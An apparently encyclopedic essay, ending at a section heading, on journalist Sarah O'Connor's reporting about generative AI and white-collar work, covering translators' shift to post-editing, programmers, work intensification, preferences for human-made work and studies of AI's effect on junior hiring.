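# Sarah O'Connor on generative AI and the future of white-collar work

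## O'Connor's writing on AI and the debate it joined

Sarah O'Connor is a British journalist who writes about work for the Financial Times (FT). Since 2023 she has followed the arrival of generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, code, images or sound on request) in white-collar work. She thinks that for now AI is more likely to make these jobs worse than to abolish them, and that the result in a given workplace depends largely on who controls the tools. Some company heads expect far heavier job losses than she does, and at least one prominent economist is more hopeful.

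O'Connor joined the FT in 2007 and has reported from London, Washington and Reykjavik, according to The Orwell Foundation's profile *Sarah O'Connor*. She is now an associate editor with a weekly column. In 2018 she shared an Orwell Prize with John Burn-Murdoch, the paper's chief data reporter, for a story about globalisation and small towns. The two started The AI Shift, a weekly newsletter for FT subscribers, in October 2025, according to Roush's *FT is launching an AI newsletter* (2025). They were still writing it together in June 2026, when Marston's *We Are Not Machines* (2026) described the launch of O'Connor's first book, also called *We Are Not Machines* (2026). The book takes its title from the slogan of Swedish miners who went on strike in Kiruna in 1969, as Klassekampen's *Hva om KI ikke stjeler jobben din* (2026) explains.

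### From techno-optimism to doubt

O'Connor has spent much of her career writing about bad jobs, and for a long time she expected machines to get rid of them. Almost 15 years ago she visited one of Amazon's first British warehouses, where workers told her they felt the company treated them like robots. She told Allen in *The real risk of AI*, an August 2026 interview, that she had wondered why Amazon did not bring in actual robots. The Spectator Australia's *Will robots simply bore us to extinction?* (2026) traces the same view to a column she wrote about a decade ago. She has since publicly taken it back, both in an FT piece that Boing Boing shared in *Sarah "O'" Connor tells the Financial Times why she was wrong* and in the interview with Allen, where she called it "hopelessly naive".

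O'Connor was partway between the two positions when she published *We are all secretaries now* (O'Connor, 2023) on 28 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. The column asked what had become of office support staff. Automation and outsourcing had taken part of their work, she wrote, and employers had passed the rest to everybody else through "self-service" software for travel, expenses, procurement and personnel matters. A public health consultant at a British local authority told her that he now found IT equipment for new recruits and published job adverts. Another worker had offered a junior colleague a share of his expenses money to file his claims. In her account, employers persisted because they can easily count the wages they save on a secretary but struggle to measure the hours that better-paid people lose.

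In the piece that The Irish Times reprinted as *Where did all the secretaries and support staff go?* (2023), O'Connor wrote that she was "optimistic" that AI could take this administrative work away again. Microsoft and Google were building tools to write up meetings, and she could imagine photographing her receipts and telling the software to file them. She did not expect the secretaries to return, since ten of the 30 occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected to shrink fastest were secretarial or administrative.

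O'Connor then took a caution from the historian Daniel T. Rodgers. Nineteenth-century factory owners first mechanised their most intricate jobs, rather than their dullest, because those cost the most in wages. Machines soon took over the complex motions of the shoe pegger, and people stayed on to feed the machines. O'Connor granted that an office is a very different place, and in one respect the analogy is weaker than she allowed. An inventor had to choose which motion to mechanise, whereas a firm that pays for a general-purpose AI model can apply it to minutes, expenses and first drafts all at once. But the incentive Rodgers described still exists, and because of it O'Connor advised workers to decide early what they want from the technology. She wanted to use it for her expenses but not for the first drafts of her columns.

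Most of her other FT columns from 2023 and 2024 are behind the newspaper's paywall, and one column is weak evidence of her views over two years. The later shift is easier to follow because she described it herself. For the book, she went back to Amazon and visited a new warehouse outside Birmingham. Low, flat robots now slide under the shelving units and carry them to workers standing at gaps in a fence. One light shows the worker where to look on the shelf and another shows which box to fill. O'Connor tried the job and found it did not require "a single decision".

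In Info-Tech Research Group's podcast *AI CEOs Are Lying About the Future of Work*, O'Connor gave a mixed verdict on Amazon's new warehouse. Robots had arrived, as she once hoped, and had taken over the walking. The warehouse is more productive, handling perhaps three or four times as many items an hour by her rough estimate, and she accepts Amazon's statement that the work is safer. But some workers found it more boring and lonelier than the old job, and a man who had asked for a transfer there because robots sounded exciting later transferred back. She still thinks technology can improve work if many people make an effort to ensure that it does.

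### Why she distrusts forecasts

O'Connor finds people whose jobs have already begun to change and asks them about it. For the book, she talked to software developers and translators, went down a mine in northern Sweden and spent several days with community nurses in the Netherlands. She told Info-Tech Research Group that two things about the public argument had annoyed her. It consisted almost entirely of predictions, although AI was already changing workplaces that a reporter could visit. The predictions also came from people at the top, namely technology executives, who have a product to sell, and economists, whose work she respects but finds abstract.

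Interviews can capture things that a model of the labour market would miss, such as the pace of work, the rate of pay and whether anyone consulted the staff. They are much worse at showing how common an experience is. O'Connor deliberately chose places where the disruption was visible, so her cases show what can happen but not how often it does. She also says that she met very few people who had lost their jobs outright to AI or robots, but a reporter who visits workplaces will mostly meet people who still have work, and will not meet the graduate whom a firm never hired.

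Her complaint about the economists concerns a measure they call exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. To estimate it, they split each occupation into tasks and judge which of them a language model can handle. The results vary widely, and O'Connor doubts that they would help anyone much even if they agreed. An invented example shows why. Suppose an administrator in a university department divides a 40-hour week equally among five tasks:

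| Task | Hours now | What AI does | Hours left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing expenses | 8 | Reads the receipts and files the claim | 0 |
| Writing up meetings | 8 | Drafts minutes for the administrator to correct | 4 |
| Booking travel | 8 | Suggests itineraries for the administrator to choose from | 4 |
| Helping colleagues in difficulty | 8 | Nothing | 8 |
| Deciding which requests come first | 8 | Nothing | 8 |

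AI can do or speed up three of the five tasks, so the job's exposure is 60 per cent. AI does the expenses in the administrator's place, which economists call automation, and helps the administrator with the minutes and the travel, which they call augmentation. The week's work falls from 40 hours to 24.

A university with ten such administrators could respond in three ways, and exposure is 60 per cent in all of them. It could keep all ten and give them shorter weeks, or more time for colleagues in difficulty. It could keep six and dismiss four, since ten times 24 hours makes six full working weeks. Or it could dismiss all ten and leave the remaining tasks to the lecturers, much as employers did in O'Connor's account of the vanished secretaries.

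The split between automation and augmentation does not settle the matter either. In January 2024 the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could affect 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, raising productivity in about half of them and replacing the other half in part or in whole. Naked Capitalism's *The Brave New World of Employment Under AI* (2024) objected that employers may need fewer workers in the first group too if each worker produces more. The administrator's week supports this objection, since half of the 16 hours saved come from tasks on which AI only assists. The objection fails where cheaper work creates enough new demand to fill the hours, but a list of tasks cannot show in advance where that will happen.

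### Fewer jobs, wider expertise or worse work

The best-known forecast of large losses comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In May 2025 he said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. He named technology, finance, law and consulting among the fields at risk. He said most people did not know this was coming, and Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying he spoke out because the producers of the technology have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming".

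A month later, at the Aspen Ideas Festival, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, went further. Speaking up for factory workers, builders and the people who install heating systems, he said American schools pushed too many children towards university and office jobs, when AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers in the U.S." (Fortune, 2025). He also claimed that entry-level hiring at technology companies had halved since 2019 (Fortune, 2025).

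The two statements differ, though they are often treated as the same claim. Amodei said what could happen to beginners within a given period, while Farley said what would happen to workers at all levels and gave no date. The fall in hiring that Farley cited began three years before ChatGPT existed. O'Connor's remark about people with a product to sell applies to Amodei, whose warning is also a claim about how capable his product is. It applies less to Farley, whose company buys such products.

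Their view is worth taking seriously because AI applies to such a broad range of work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left others for people to move to. If AI improves at most office tasks at once, a displaced clerk or junior lawyer has fewer jobs to move to, and firms can do without beginners first because they often do the simplest work.

Amodei has kept to his warning, with some changes of emphasis. In May 2026 Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was "changing the narrative". But in June, according to the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (2026), Amodei wrote that there was still a considerable chance of severe and lasting job losses, whatever anyone did to soften them. In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, as Lichtenberg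 (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. This counts against the early end of Amodei's range but does not refute his forecast, which runs to May 2030. In September Anthropic set out three levels of disruption for the US job market. Jassem (2026) took the headline figure in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* from these, and gave the period as four years.

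David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the hopeful case in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild the Middle Class*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in February 2024. He argued that computers made information and calculation cheap, which removed many clerical and production jobs in the middle of the pay scale and raised the value of professionals who use information to make decisions. He thought AI might reverse this pattern because it can support judgement. Workers with a sound basic training could then take on some of the decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and software engineers. His model is the American nurse practitioner, a nurse with an additional degree who diagnoses and prescribes, which only doctors used to do. Autor did not think that AI could make an expert of someone with no training, and he presented the reversal as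 a possibility rather than a forecast.

Gillian Tett had written about similar hopes in O'Connor's newspaper a month earlier. Her column *For all our fear of AI dystopia*, which FT Chinese carries, discussed the rapper will.i.am's idea that AI could bring marginalised people into the mainstream economy. MIT's Shaping the Future of Work Initiative (2024) noted that she cited an older paper by Autor on why so many jobs remained despite automation.

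O'Connor disagrees with both camps because many of the people she met fitted neither story. They still had jobs, but the work had become faster and more mechanical. Her main white-collar example is translators who now correct a machine's draft at twice the pace for half the price. Others were pleased with the change. She told Allen that the difference depended less on the technology than on whether people felt that the machines worked for them or that they worked for the machines. Flanagan (2026), reviewing the book in *What are we building?*, also takes its central concern to be who decides.

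An obvious weakness of this view is that an employer who uses people to fill the gaps in an automated system needs them only as long as the gaps last. Amazon keeps its pickers because robots cannot yet match the human hand. If the machines improve, workers whose jobs have become worse may later lose them, and O'Connor's interviews from the mid-2020s could not have shown this. Amodei could therefore accept everything she reports and still expect his forecast to prove right by 2030.

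Her disagreement with Autor is of another kind, because their differing descriptions of the same event can both be true, of different people. When a machine lets less skilled people do skilled work, Autor sees wider opportunity and cheaper services. The people who already had the skill may see de-skilling, in which an employer redesigns a job so that someone with less experience can do it for less pay.

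The dispute is about what AI leaves of a job, whom it helps and who decides. Amodei and Farley expect it to leave a great many office workers with no job at all. Autor hopes it will let workers do a larger share of the expert's work, while O'Connor fears it will leave them only checking and correcting. Only a close look at particular occupations can show which of them is right, and where.

Autor's case depends on AI raising less experienced workers towards the level of experts. If AI mainly makes experienced people more productive, employers have less reason to hire beginners, and Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs becomes more plausible.

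Amodei looks mostly to government to make the decisions. He has called for better statistics, wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work, tax relief for employers who keep their staff, and training grants. Most of that would help people live with changes that somebody else has chosen, whereas O'Connor wants workers to have a say before the tools arrive.

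## What AI leaves of a job: translators, programmers and writers

O'Connor told Allen that for translators things were going "precisely the opposite way" to what technology companies have promised. The companies said AI would take over the dull parts of office work and leave people more time for the interesting parts. Her main example is Petr Čermoch, who translates subtitles for television programmes and video games from English into Czech. He found this work after years in a factory, according to The Spectator Australia, and described it to her as his dream job.

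### From translating to checking

The job involved more decisions than a viewer would guess. Czech has a formal and an informal word for "you" where English has only one, so Čermoch had to judge how well two characters knew each other and when in a series they would switch from one form to the other. Jokes were harder still, because a pun seldom works in a second language and a reference to American life may mean nothing in Prague. He enjoyed looking for something that would be funny in Czech instead. O'Connor's favourite example of this skill is the English name of the dog in the Asterix comics. His French name, Idéfix, means an obsession, and the translators called him Dogmatix.

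Many agencies that pass subtitling work to freelancers have since stopped paying people to translate from scratch. An agency now machine-translates the English text and sends the Czech result to someone like Čermoch, who checks it against the original, corrects the mistakes and tries to make it sound natural, which the trade calls post-editing. One big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it made the change, O'Connor wrote in *How AI has de-skilled translation*, an edition of the Financial Times' The AI Shift published on the same day as her book.

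At the new rate, a subtitler has to get through 5 ÷ 1.5, or about 3.3, times as much video in an hour to earn the same money. If a 45-minute episode used to take Čermoch nine hours, he earned $225 for it, or $25 an hour. The same episode now pays $67.50, so to earn $25 an hour he has to finish it in two hours and 42 minutes, and watching it once takes 45 minutes of that. If he only doubles his speed, his hourly pay drops to $15. O'Connor's usual summary, "twice the pace for half the price", therefore understates the change at this agency. It fits the experience of another of her interviewees, a translator of legal, financial and academic texts, who said that agencies in her field had cut the rate per word by about 50 per cent.

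The translators O'Connor met said that correcting a draft properly takes more effort than translating. The cut might be fair if correcting took a third of the effort. Mark Rawson, who works between English and Chinese in Taiwan, has to read the original and the machine's version at the same time and question both, which he called "two or three times harder". His point is easy to believe, because a fluent sentence may still be wrong, and to find out he has to work out what the original means, which is a large part of translating it.

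The machine's draft also makes it harder to think of a better translation. In a passage from the book that Flanagan quotes, Čermoch compares post-editing to counting to a hundred while somebody whispers random numbers in his ear. Koponen, Sulubacak and colleagues (2020) found less severe views among twelve translators who had tried post-editing subtitles in four language pairs. Their impressions were on average neutral to somewhat negative. But the trial didn't put their income at risk, whereas the people O'Connor interviewed were trying to protect their hourly rate as they checked for errors.

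Many experienced translators told O'Connor that they refuse to do post-editing. Their high standards make them slow, which reduces what they can earn at the new rates. As they leave, people with less skill and experience take the work, so she describes the change as de-skilling. She has also heard that more companies are dropping the human check because they are satisfied with the raw machine translation. For the translators who worked for those companies, their jobs got worse and then disappeared, which is closer to Amodei's forecast than to O'Connor's.

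In his half of the same newsletter, John Burn-Murdoch reported that the number of translators and interpreters in the United States rose steeply until about 2010, when Google Translate became widely used, and then grew very slowly. Translators' pay relative to the economy-wide average peaked at roughly the same time. Their share of all American jobs is now almost 20 per cent below its peak, and their typical wage is consistently below the national average for the first time. These figures leave out freelancers such as Čermoch. Burn-Murdoch cited the Online Labour Index for them, which recorded a fall of almost half in new translation projects on the big online marketplaces in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Translators' relative pay began to slip some 12 years before ChatGPT existed, so generative AI did not start the decline.

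### Which part of the job the machine takes

Experienced programmers also let AI write the first draft now, and most of those O'Connor met were happy about it. They write little or no code by hand and spend the time they save planning, coordinating other teams and AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own), and deciding what is worth building. She thinks the job has become more human in some ways.

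O'Connor told Klassekampen that the difference lies in whether people like the tasks that disappear, since the translators lost what they loved about the job and the programmers did not. Burn-Murdoch made a similar point about the value of the tasks. Typing out code is laborious and follows from a solution the programmer has already found, so a programmer who hands it over keeps the problem-solving, though he noted that beginners may lose their way into the profession. In translation, the machine does the problem-solving, and the person is left with what he called a "husk of a job".

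Economists make a version of this argument that leaves out enjoyment. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas summarises a paper by David Autor and Neil Thompson that divides the tasks in an occupation into expert and inexpert ones. When accounting software took over the simpler tasks of bookkeeping clerks, the remaining work was more specialised, so wages rose and fewer people qualified for it. When inventory systems took over the harder tasks of warehouse workers, more people could do the job, so employment grew and wages fell. Translation partly fits the second pattern, because wages have fallen and less experienced people have entered, but employment has shrunk. A job that becomes easier to enter grows only if customers still want a person to do what is left of it, and some of the agencies' customers do not.

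The contrast with programmers is less sharp than O'Connor's newsletter made it. The speaker in Conffab's *Craft in the Time of Agents* surveyed software engineers in 28 countries, who reported spending less time on most tasks except code review. Over six months, their work shifted from creating code to verifying it, a move in the same direction as post-editing. *The AI-Native Developer* (Choudhuri, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a survey of more than 1,300 developers, reports that many find their work less meaningful than before. Some programmers liked writing code, and Simon Højberg, a developer whom LeadDev interviewed, thinks this is why many people entered the field. In an essay excerpted in Conffab's *The Programmer Identity Crisis*, he complained that the machines now get the puzzles and programmers become "mere operators".

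Even so, programmers have two advantages. They can check a machine's work by running the code or having an AI agent test it, which reveals many errors without anybody reading every line. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, made this point to the New York Times Magazine. Translators have no such test for a Czech joke. Programmers are also scarce and well paid. Flanagan points out that this bargaining power let them keep control over whether and how they used the tools, and she considers them "very far from representative" of workers in general.

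Other reviewers also drew darker conclusions from the book than O'Connor did. The Spectator Australia's reviewer took the chapters on software and translation as evidence that AI usually makes a job duller. Dunn (2026), in *Inside the great deprofessionalisation*, admired the reporting but called the hopeful cases exceptions. He thinks post-editing continues the programme of Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who in 1911 advised factory managers to break skilled work into small pieces and remove the worker's initiative.

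O'Connor's interviews cannot show how rare the hopeful cases are, but she was asking what makes one person win and another lose. She told an audience in Stavanger that this was the useful question, and that it would be "a bit cowardly" to conclude that AI will have winners and losers. This is a fair defence of interviews, but two occupations are very few for answering even that question. Programmers and translators differ in which tasks AI took over, in how easily they can check its output, in pay and in bargaining power. Any of these could explain why one group is happier. *Reframing the debate from a binary discussion of winners and losers* (Yang, 2026) credits the human relationships in each workplace, since all the interviewees had roughly the same AI tools. That explanation seems hasty for programmers and translators, because the tools changed their jobs in very different ways.

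### Office workers who chose the tools

A study from Berkeley's Haas business school bears on O'Connor's view that the transition goes well when people feel that the machines work for them. Xingqi Maggie Ye spent eight months observing work and meetings at a 200-person American technology company and conducted more than 40 interviews. According to ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it*, the company offered all staff an AI subscription but did not require them to use it. By O'Connor's standard, the transition there should have gone well.

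Ye and her co-author, Aruna Ranganathan, found that the employees worked faster, took on more kinds of task and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Ye told Counts that this happened in three ways. People took on work that a colleague would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, filling their breaks. They also kept several tasks running at once, with AI working on one while they attended to another. In the moment, the employees spoke of momentum and new abilities, but looking back over a longer period, they described themselves as busier and less able to switch off.

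Ye expects the extra effort to become the norm, because managers get used to the higher output. Willison (2026), who likes these tools, recognised the pattern and called the productivity boost "exhausting". The same pattern may be present in a larger group. Multitudes, which sells software for tracking programmers' work, assessed more than 500 developers. Scientific American reported that, with AI, they merged 27.2 per cent more pieces of finished code and submitted 19.6 per cent more work outside their usual hours.

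The Haas study covers a single firm in an industry enthusiastic about AI, and its authors call it work in progress, but it still exposes a gap in O'Connor's account. Most of her unhappy interviewees had an employer or agency setting the pace, and she puts much of the blame on that. At this company the employees set their own pace, and it still gradually increased. Control over a tool helps, but it may not protect people from colleagues who answer messages late at night.

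### Cheaper subtitles and worse ones

The best objection to this sympathy for translators is that other people matter too. Burn-Murdoch wrote that automation was bringing a very useful service to more people than ever and at lower cost, which was "surely a positive". Marston, who shared O'Connor's concern for the translators, asked who would now go back to a world without Google Translate. A small firm that could never have afforded a translator can now read a foreign supplier's contract, and no translator has lost work as a result.

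O'Connor accepts that people are often sensible to trade quality for a lower price. She gave Allen the example of the framework knitters among the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. The knitters made stockings in one piece and despised the new "cut-ups", which less skilled workers stitched together from pieces of cloth. The cut-ups fell apart sooner, but mechanisation let many more people own a change of clothes. She worries that people may not know they are making the trade. She once put on the portable CD player she had been given at 13 and could not believe how good it sounded, because years of free streaming had made her forget. People who need subtitles are even worse off, since they usually cannot understand the original well enough to notice what is missing.

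As evidence that the product has got worse, O'Connor cited a big Swedish study that compared one television show's subtitles before and after the switch to post-editing and found a decline on every measure. Her description mostly matches *Subtitles in the 2020s* (Hagström and Pedersen, 2022), but that study covered a range of daytime documentaries and reality series rather than one show. It compared 13 episodes from before the switch with 13 from after it, all with Swedish subtitles from the same company. Hagström, a long-time professional subtitler, graded every error by how much it would disturb a viewer, and Pedersen checked a random sample.

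| | Before post-editing | After post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | 5,426 | 6,481 |
| All errors | 112 | 734 |
| Errors per 100 subtitles | 2 | 11 |
| Errors of meaning | 11 | 135 |
| Errors of style | 2 | 13 |
| Serious errors | 0 | 19 |

Most of the later errors were small, such as an awkward line break. In one, a man who disliked having a washing machine in the bathroom seemed, in the Swedish subtitle, to dislike having it in the toilet. But errors of meaning had increased twelvefold, often because the subtitle left out something the viewer needed. Hagström and Pedersen found only a minor difference in style, so "every metric" is a slight exaggeration.

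The study's date is a bigger problem for O'Connor's use of it. The later episodes went out between July and September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT and just after the company had changed its system. Hagström and Pedersen themselves suggested that the post-editors might not yet have had proper training and that the machines would improve. Later work supports their suggestion about the machines. Vincent, Prescott and colleagues (2024), in *A Case Study on Contextual Machine Translation*, gave a system background information about the programme it was translating, and post-editors then marked significantly fewer errors of context. Choosing between two forms of "you" requires that kind of information. When Koglin, Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Quality assessment of machine-translated post-edited subtitles*, asked Brazilian translators to judge post-edited subtitles, about three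 quarters rated them satisfactory or very satisfactory.

The Swedish study therefore shows what happened when one company introduced post-editing with the machines of 2020. It is good evidence that a firm will broadcast worse work if it is cheaper, but poor evidence of how good AI translation is now. It is even less clear what viewers lose as a result, which the Stockholm University project *Machine translation and viewer comprehension and experience* set out to test.

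### The copywriter and the humanizer

AI can spoil a writing job even when the employer still wants a person to do the writing. One of O'Connor's interviewees writes for a biotech company in Georgia and likes researching complicated science and explaining it clearly. Her manager noticed that the company's pages were slipping in Google's rankings and suspected that Google was ranking them lower because it took them for AI writing. He put the copywriters' articles through an AI detector, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be machine-written, and it flagged all of them.

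She was furious, because she had written hers herself. During the meeting she typed out what her manager was saying, ran it through the same detector and showed him that it rated his words as substantially AI-written too. He laughed but kept his new rule, which requires her to put each article through the detector and, if the score is too high, through a "humanizer", an AI program that rewrites text to get it past detectors. The humanizer did this partly by adding spelling mistakes and bad grammar.

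Nobody established that Google had marked the pages down for that reason, and a sensible manager could have dropped the procedure. The case is odd, and O'Connor does not suggest it is common. But the copywriter's trouble differs from Čermoch's. She lost control of her own sentences because other people could no longer tell who had written them, not because the machine had taken over the part of the job she liked.

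O'Connor experienced this herself in a small way. While checking a late edit of her book, she found that a sentence in the conclusion, which she had written long before and was proud of, now sounded to her like ChatGPT. She replaced it with a plainer one and still does not know whether she was right to.

### Whether people will pay for human work

O'Connor told that story in her May 2026 Financial Times column *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans?*, a reply to Alex Imas, an economist whom Google DeepMind had just appointed to study the economics of advanced AI. Imas argues that as people grow richer, they spend a larger share of their money on things that are valued partly because of the person who made them. When machines made food cheap, Americans bought other goods and services with money they saved, and farming's share of the workforce fell from about 40 per cent in 1900 to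 under 2 per cent. If AI makes most goods cheap, Imas expects spending and jobs to move towards teachers, nurses, therapists, craftspeople and artists.

O'Connor agreed that this is a good reason to doubt forecasts of a world without work. Her first reservation was that if the gains from automation go to a small group, everyone else may end up competing to please that group, a much less attractive prospect than neighbours buying one another's chopping boards.

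Her second reservation was that buyers need to know what they are buying. Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for physical art prints and gave them varying accounts of AI's part in making the prints. Even "trace amounts of AI involvement" lowered the bids substantially. This seems to be partly because people regard anything a machine helped to make as endlessly reproducible. Bidders valued a human-made print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy, compared with 21 per cent more for an AI-generated one.

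Those bidders had a description to go by. People without one are poor judges, as O'Connor noted, citing an experiment that matches the one in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025). Zhu and Molnar showed 647 Americans emails from imaginary senders. Readers who knew that AI had written the message thought much less of the sender. If nobody mentioned AI, they judged the sender just as they would have judged someone who had written every word, although 46 per cent of them had used AI for their own messages in the previous two weeks.

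A later study, *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), makes the problem look worse for artists. It analysed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to pick out the human-made works among 50 pictures. The median score was 60 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. People were 22 percentage points more likely to believe that a person had made a picture if it was their favourite. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI-generated favourite. A customer who wants to support human artists may therefore buy an AI-generated picture, and the more they like it, the less likely they are to suspect that AI made it.

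The preference for human work may also be weaker when money is involved. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people the beginning of a short story and told some of them that AI had written it. Those readers rated it lower but were willing to pay about as much as the others to finish it, which is more discouraging for writers than the result of the experiment with prints. Both results can be right, because a print, unlike a story, is something its owner can show to visitors.

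O'Connor expects some artists to find ways round the problem. Illustrators have told her they now film themselves at work for their customers, and she thinks live music will grow. She is more doubtful about labels that certify a product as human-made, because people disagree about how much AI a maker may use before the label becomes false. None of this would help Čermoch much, because his customer is an agency that knows how it made the subtitles and prefers the cheaper method, and the viewers in Prague never learn that the agency had a choice.

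## Whether AI helps beginners or experienced staff

Post-editing hurt experienced translators but opened their trade to people with less skill. Three studies published in 2023 suggested that AI might open up other office work in a similar way. On average, participants became more productive with AI, and the weaker or newer workers gained most.

### The early experiments

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each did two writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email, and a randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT for the second. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used it. With ChatGPT, people finished in about 16 minutes instead of 27, and the quality of their work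 rose by 18 per cent. Those who had done badly on the first task gained one or two points on a seven-point scale. The best writers kept their grades and finished sooner.

Most people given ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing, and those who used it scored no higher than its unedited output. The gap between good and bad writers therefore narrowed largely because the graders were mostly reading ChatGPT's writing from both groups. An employer might wonder what the weaker writers were adding. Noy and Zhang left open whether a company would want one senior advertising manager directing ChatGPT or ten juniors writing prompts and editing. They also warned that, unlike much real office work, their tasks didn't require knowledge of a particular company or careful fact-checking.

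In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,179 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant at different times while doing their ordinary jobs. The number of problems agents resolved per hour rose by 14 per cent on average, and by 34 per cent among novices. In the published version, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) put the average at 15 per cent and found that the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Novices probably gained more because the assistant passed on to them what the best agents already knew.

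*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a later experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. AI improved the agents' conversations with customers but did not lead to better solutions to the customers' problems, and it disrupted the work of the top performers.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated in 2023, found the same levelling among management consultants. With GPT-4, consultants who had done poorly without AI improved by 43 per cent and the stronger ones by 17 per cent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 could be the great skill leveler for consultants*. If a weak consultant's report scored 50 without AI and a strong one's scored 70, these gains would raise the scores to about 72 and 82, roughly halving the gap.

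If a newcomer with AI can do nearly as well as a veteran, an employer has less reason to pay extra for experience and more reason to give newcomers a chance. These findings were the best early evidence for David Autor's hope that AI would let more people do expert work. But all three studies measured people already doing the work, so they could not show whether employers would keep hiring as many people to do it.

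### How helping juniors can reduce the need for them

Beginners often learn a profession by doing its routine tasks, which are also the easiest for an employer to give to AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) explains how a tool can help beginners most and still reduce demand for them. A technology is seniority-biased if it raises demand for experienced workers more than for beginners.

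An imaginary firm has ten junior analysts, who together work 400 hours a week. AI takes over 150 hours of routine drafting and makes the juniors 25 per cent faster at everything else. The remaining 250 hours of work now take 200, which is enough for five people. The more AI speeds up the juniors, the fewer the firm needs for the same work. It would keep all ten only if it found them another 200 hours of work a week, either from new customers or by giving them tasks that senior staff do now.

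Autor hopes that juniors will take on those senior tasks, and Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for signs of this in American job adverts. At firms that had adopted generative AI, tasks AI can do became less common in adverts for junior jobs, but senior tasks did not become measurably more common in them.

They also used the online résumés of about 65 million workers to compare employment at firms that had adopted AI and firms that had not. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, as 10,433 had by March 2025. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to the other firms, by about 9 per cent after six quarters, while senior employment continued on its earlier path. Junior employment fell mostly because adopters hired fewer juniors, and the juniors already there became less likely to leave.

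The fall began within months of ChatGPT's release, which seems too soon for firms to have worked out how to use it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that some employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. Any that did may start hiring again if AI does less than they expected, although it has improved a great deal since 2023.

### Denmark, lawyers and young programmers

In her July 2025 Financial Times column, *Pity the policymakers in the AI jobs tsunami*, O'Connor found the signs of AI's effect on jobs contradictory. She contrasted Jim Farley's forecast for white-collar workers with a Danish study that had found "no significant impact on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation". The study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of their pay and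 hours. It covered 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect and ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent, as FlowingData (2025) noted.

The update, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), follows the workers until December 2024 and rules out effects above 2 per cent on their pay and hours. Their jobs did change, which supports O'Connor's decision to look inside workplaces. Most people who saved time with a chatbot spent it on other tasks, and some had new duties such as checking what AI produced.

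The update also provides some support for Autor. Danes who used chatbots were more likely to have changed occupation, particularly to clerical work and IT support, which do not require formal credentials. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. They may have been unusually ambitious people who would have moved anyway, and there were too few of them to raise the average.

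The Danish and American results on beginners conflict. Humlum and Vestergaard also found falling employment among young Danes in exposed occupations, but it had fallen just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbots, which is evidence against blaming AI. However, about 40 per cent of workers had used chatbots even where employers did not promote them, so the two groups of workplaces may have differed less in chatbot use than in policy. The comparison would also miss an employer that had stopped recruiting because it expected to get chatbots later.

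O'Connor's second sign was that salaries for newly qualified lawyers were "surging", although AI seemed well suited to junior legal work. She reasoned that a price does not usually rise when demand falls. That holds for a single product with a single price, but law firms can recruit fewer people and still bid against each other for the best of them. In Britain, newly qualified lawyers have already finished training, so their salaries are weak evidence of how many trainees firms are taking on.

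By May 2026 the news about junior lawyers was worse. Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* cited a 2025 report on the American legal market that found firms had slowed their hiring of junior lawyers or shrunk their summer programmes for students. Large firms have long charged clients for many hours of junior work, such as reviewing documents, and juniors learned the profession by doing it. Nik Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, said that if AI does this work, "there's no real material anymore for them to train on". His colleague Tiffany Tucker thinks AI may create new legal jobs instead, and that students who can use it will be in demand. Both could be right for a while, since a firm may compete for a few students with AI skills and turn the rest away.

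O'Connor's clearest warning was about young programmers. She cited an analysis by Oxford Economics, a consultancy, which found that American employment in computing and mathematical occupations since 2022 had risen by 0.8 per cent among people over 27 and fallen by 8 per cent among those aged 22 to 27. She wrote that the machines seemed to be displacing "their makers' apprentices". AI is probably only part of the reason, since the fall in technology hiring that Farley cited is measured from 2019, well before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, also attribute the steep fall among young developers to several causes.

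### What else could explain the fall in hiring

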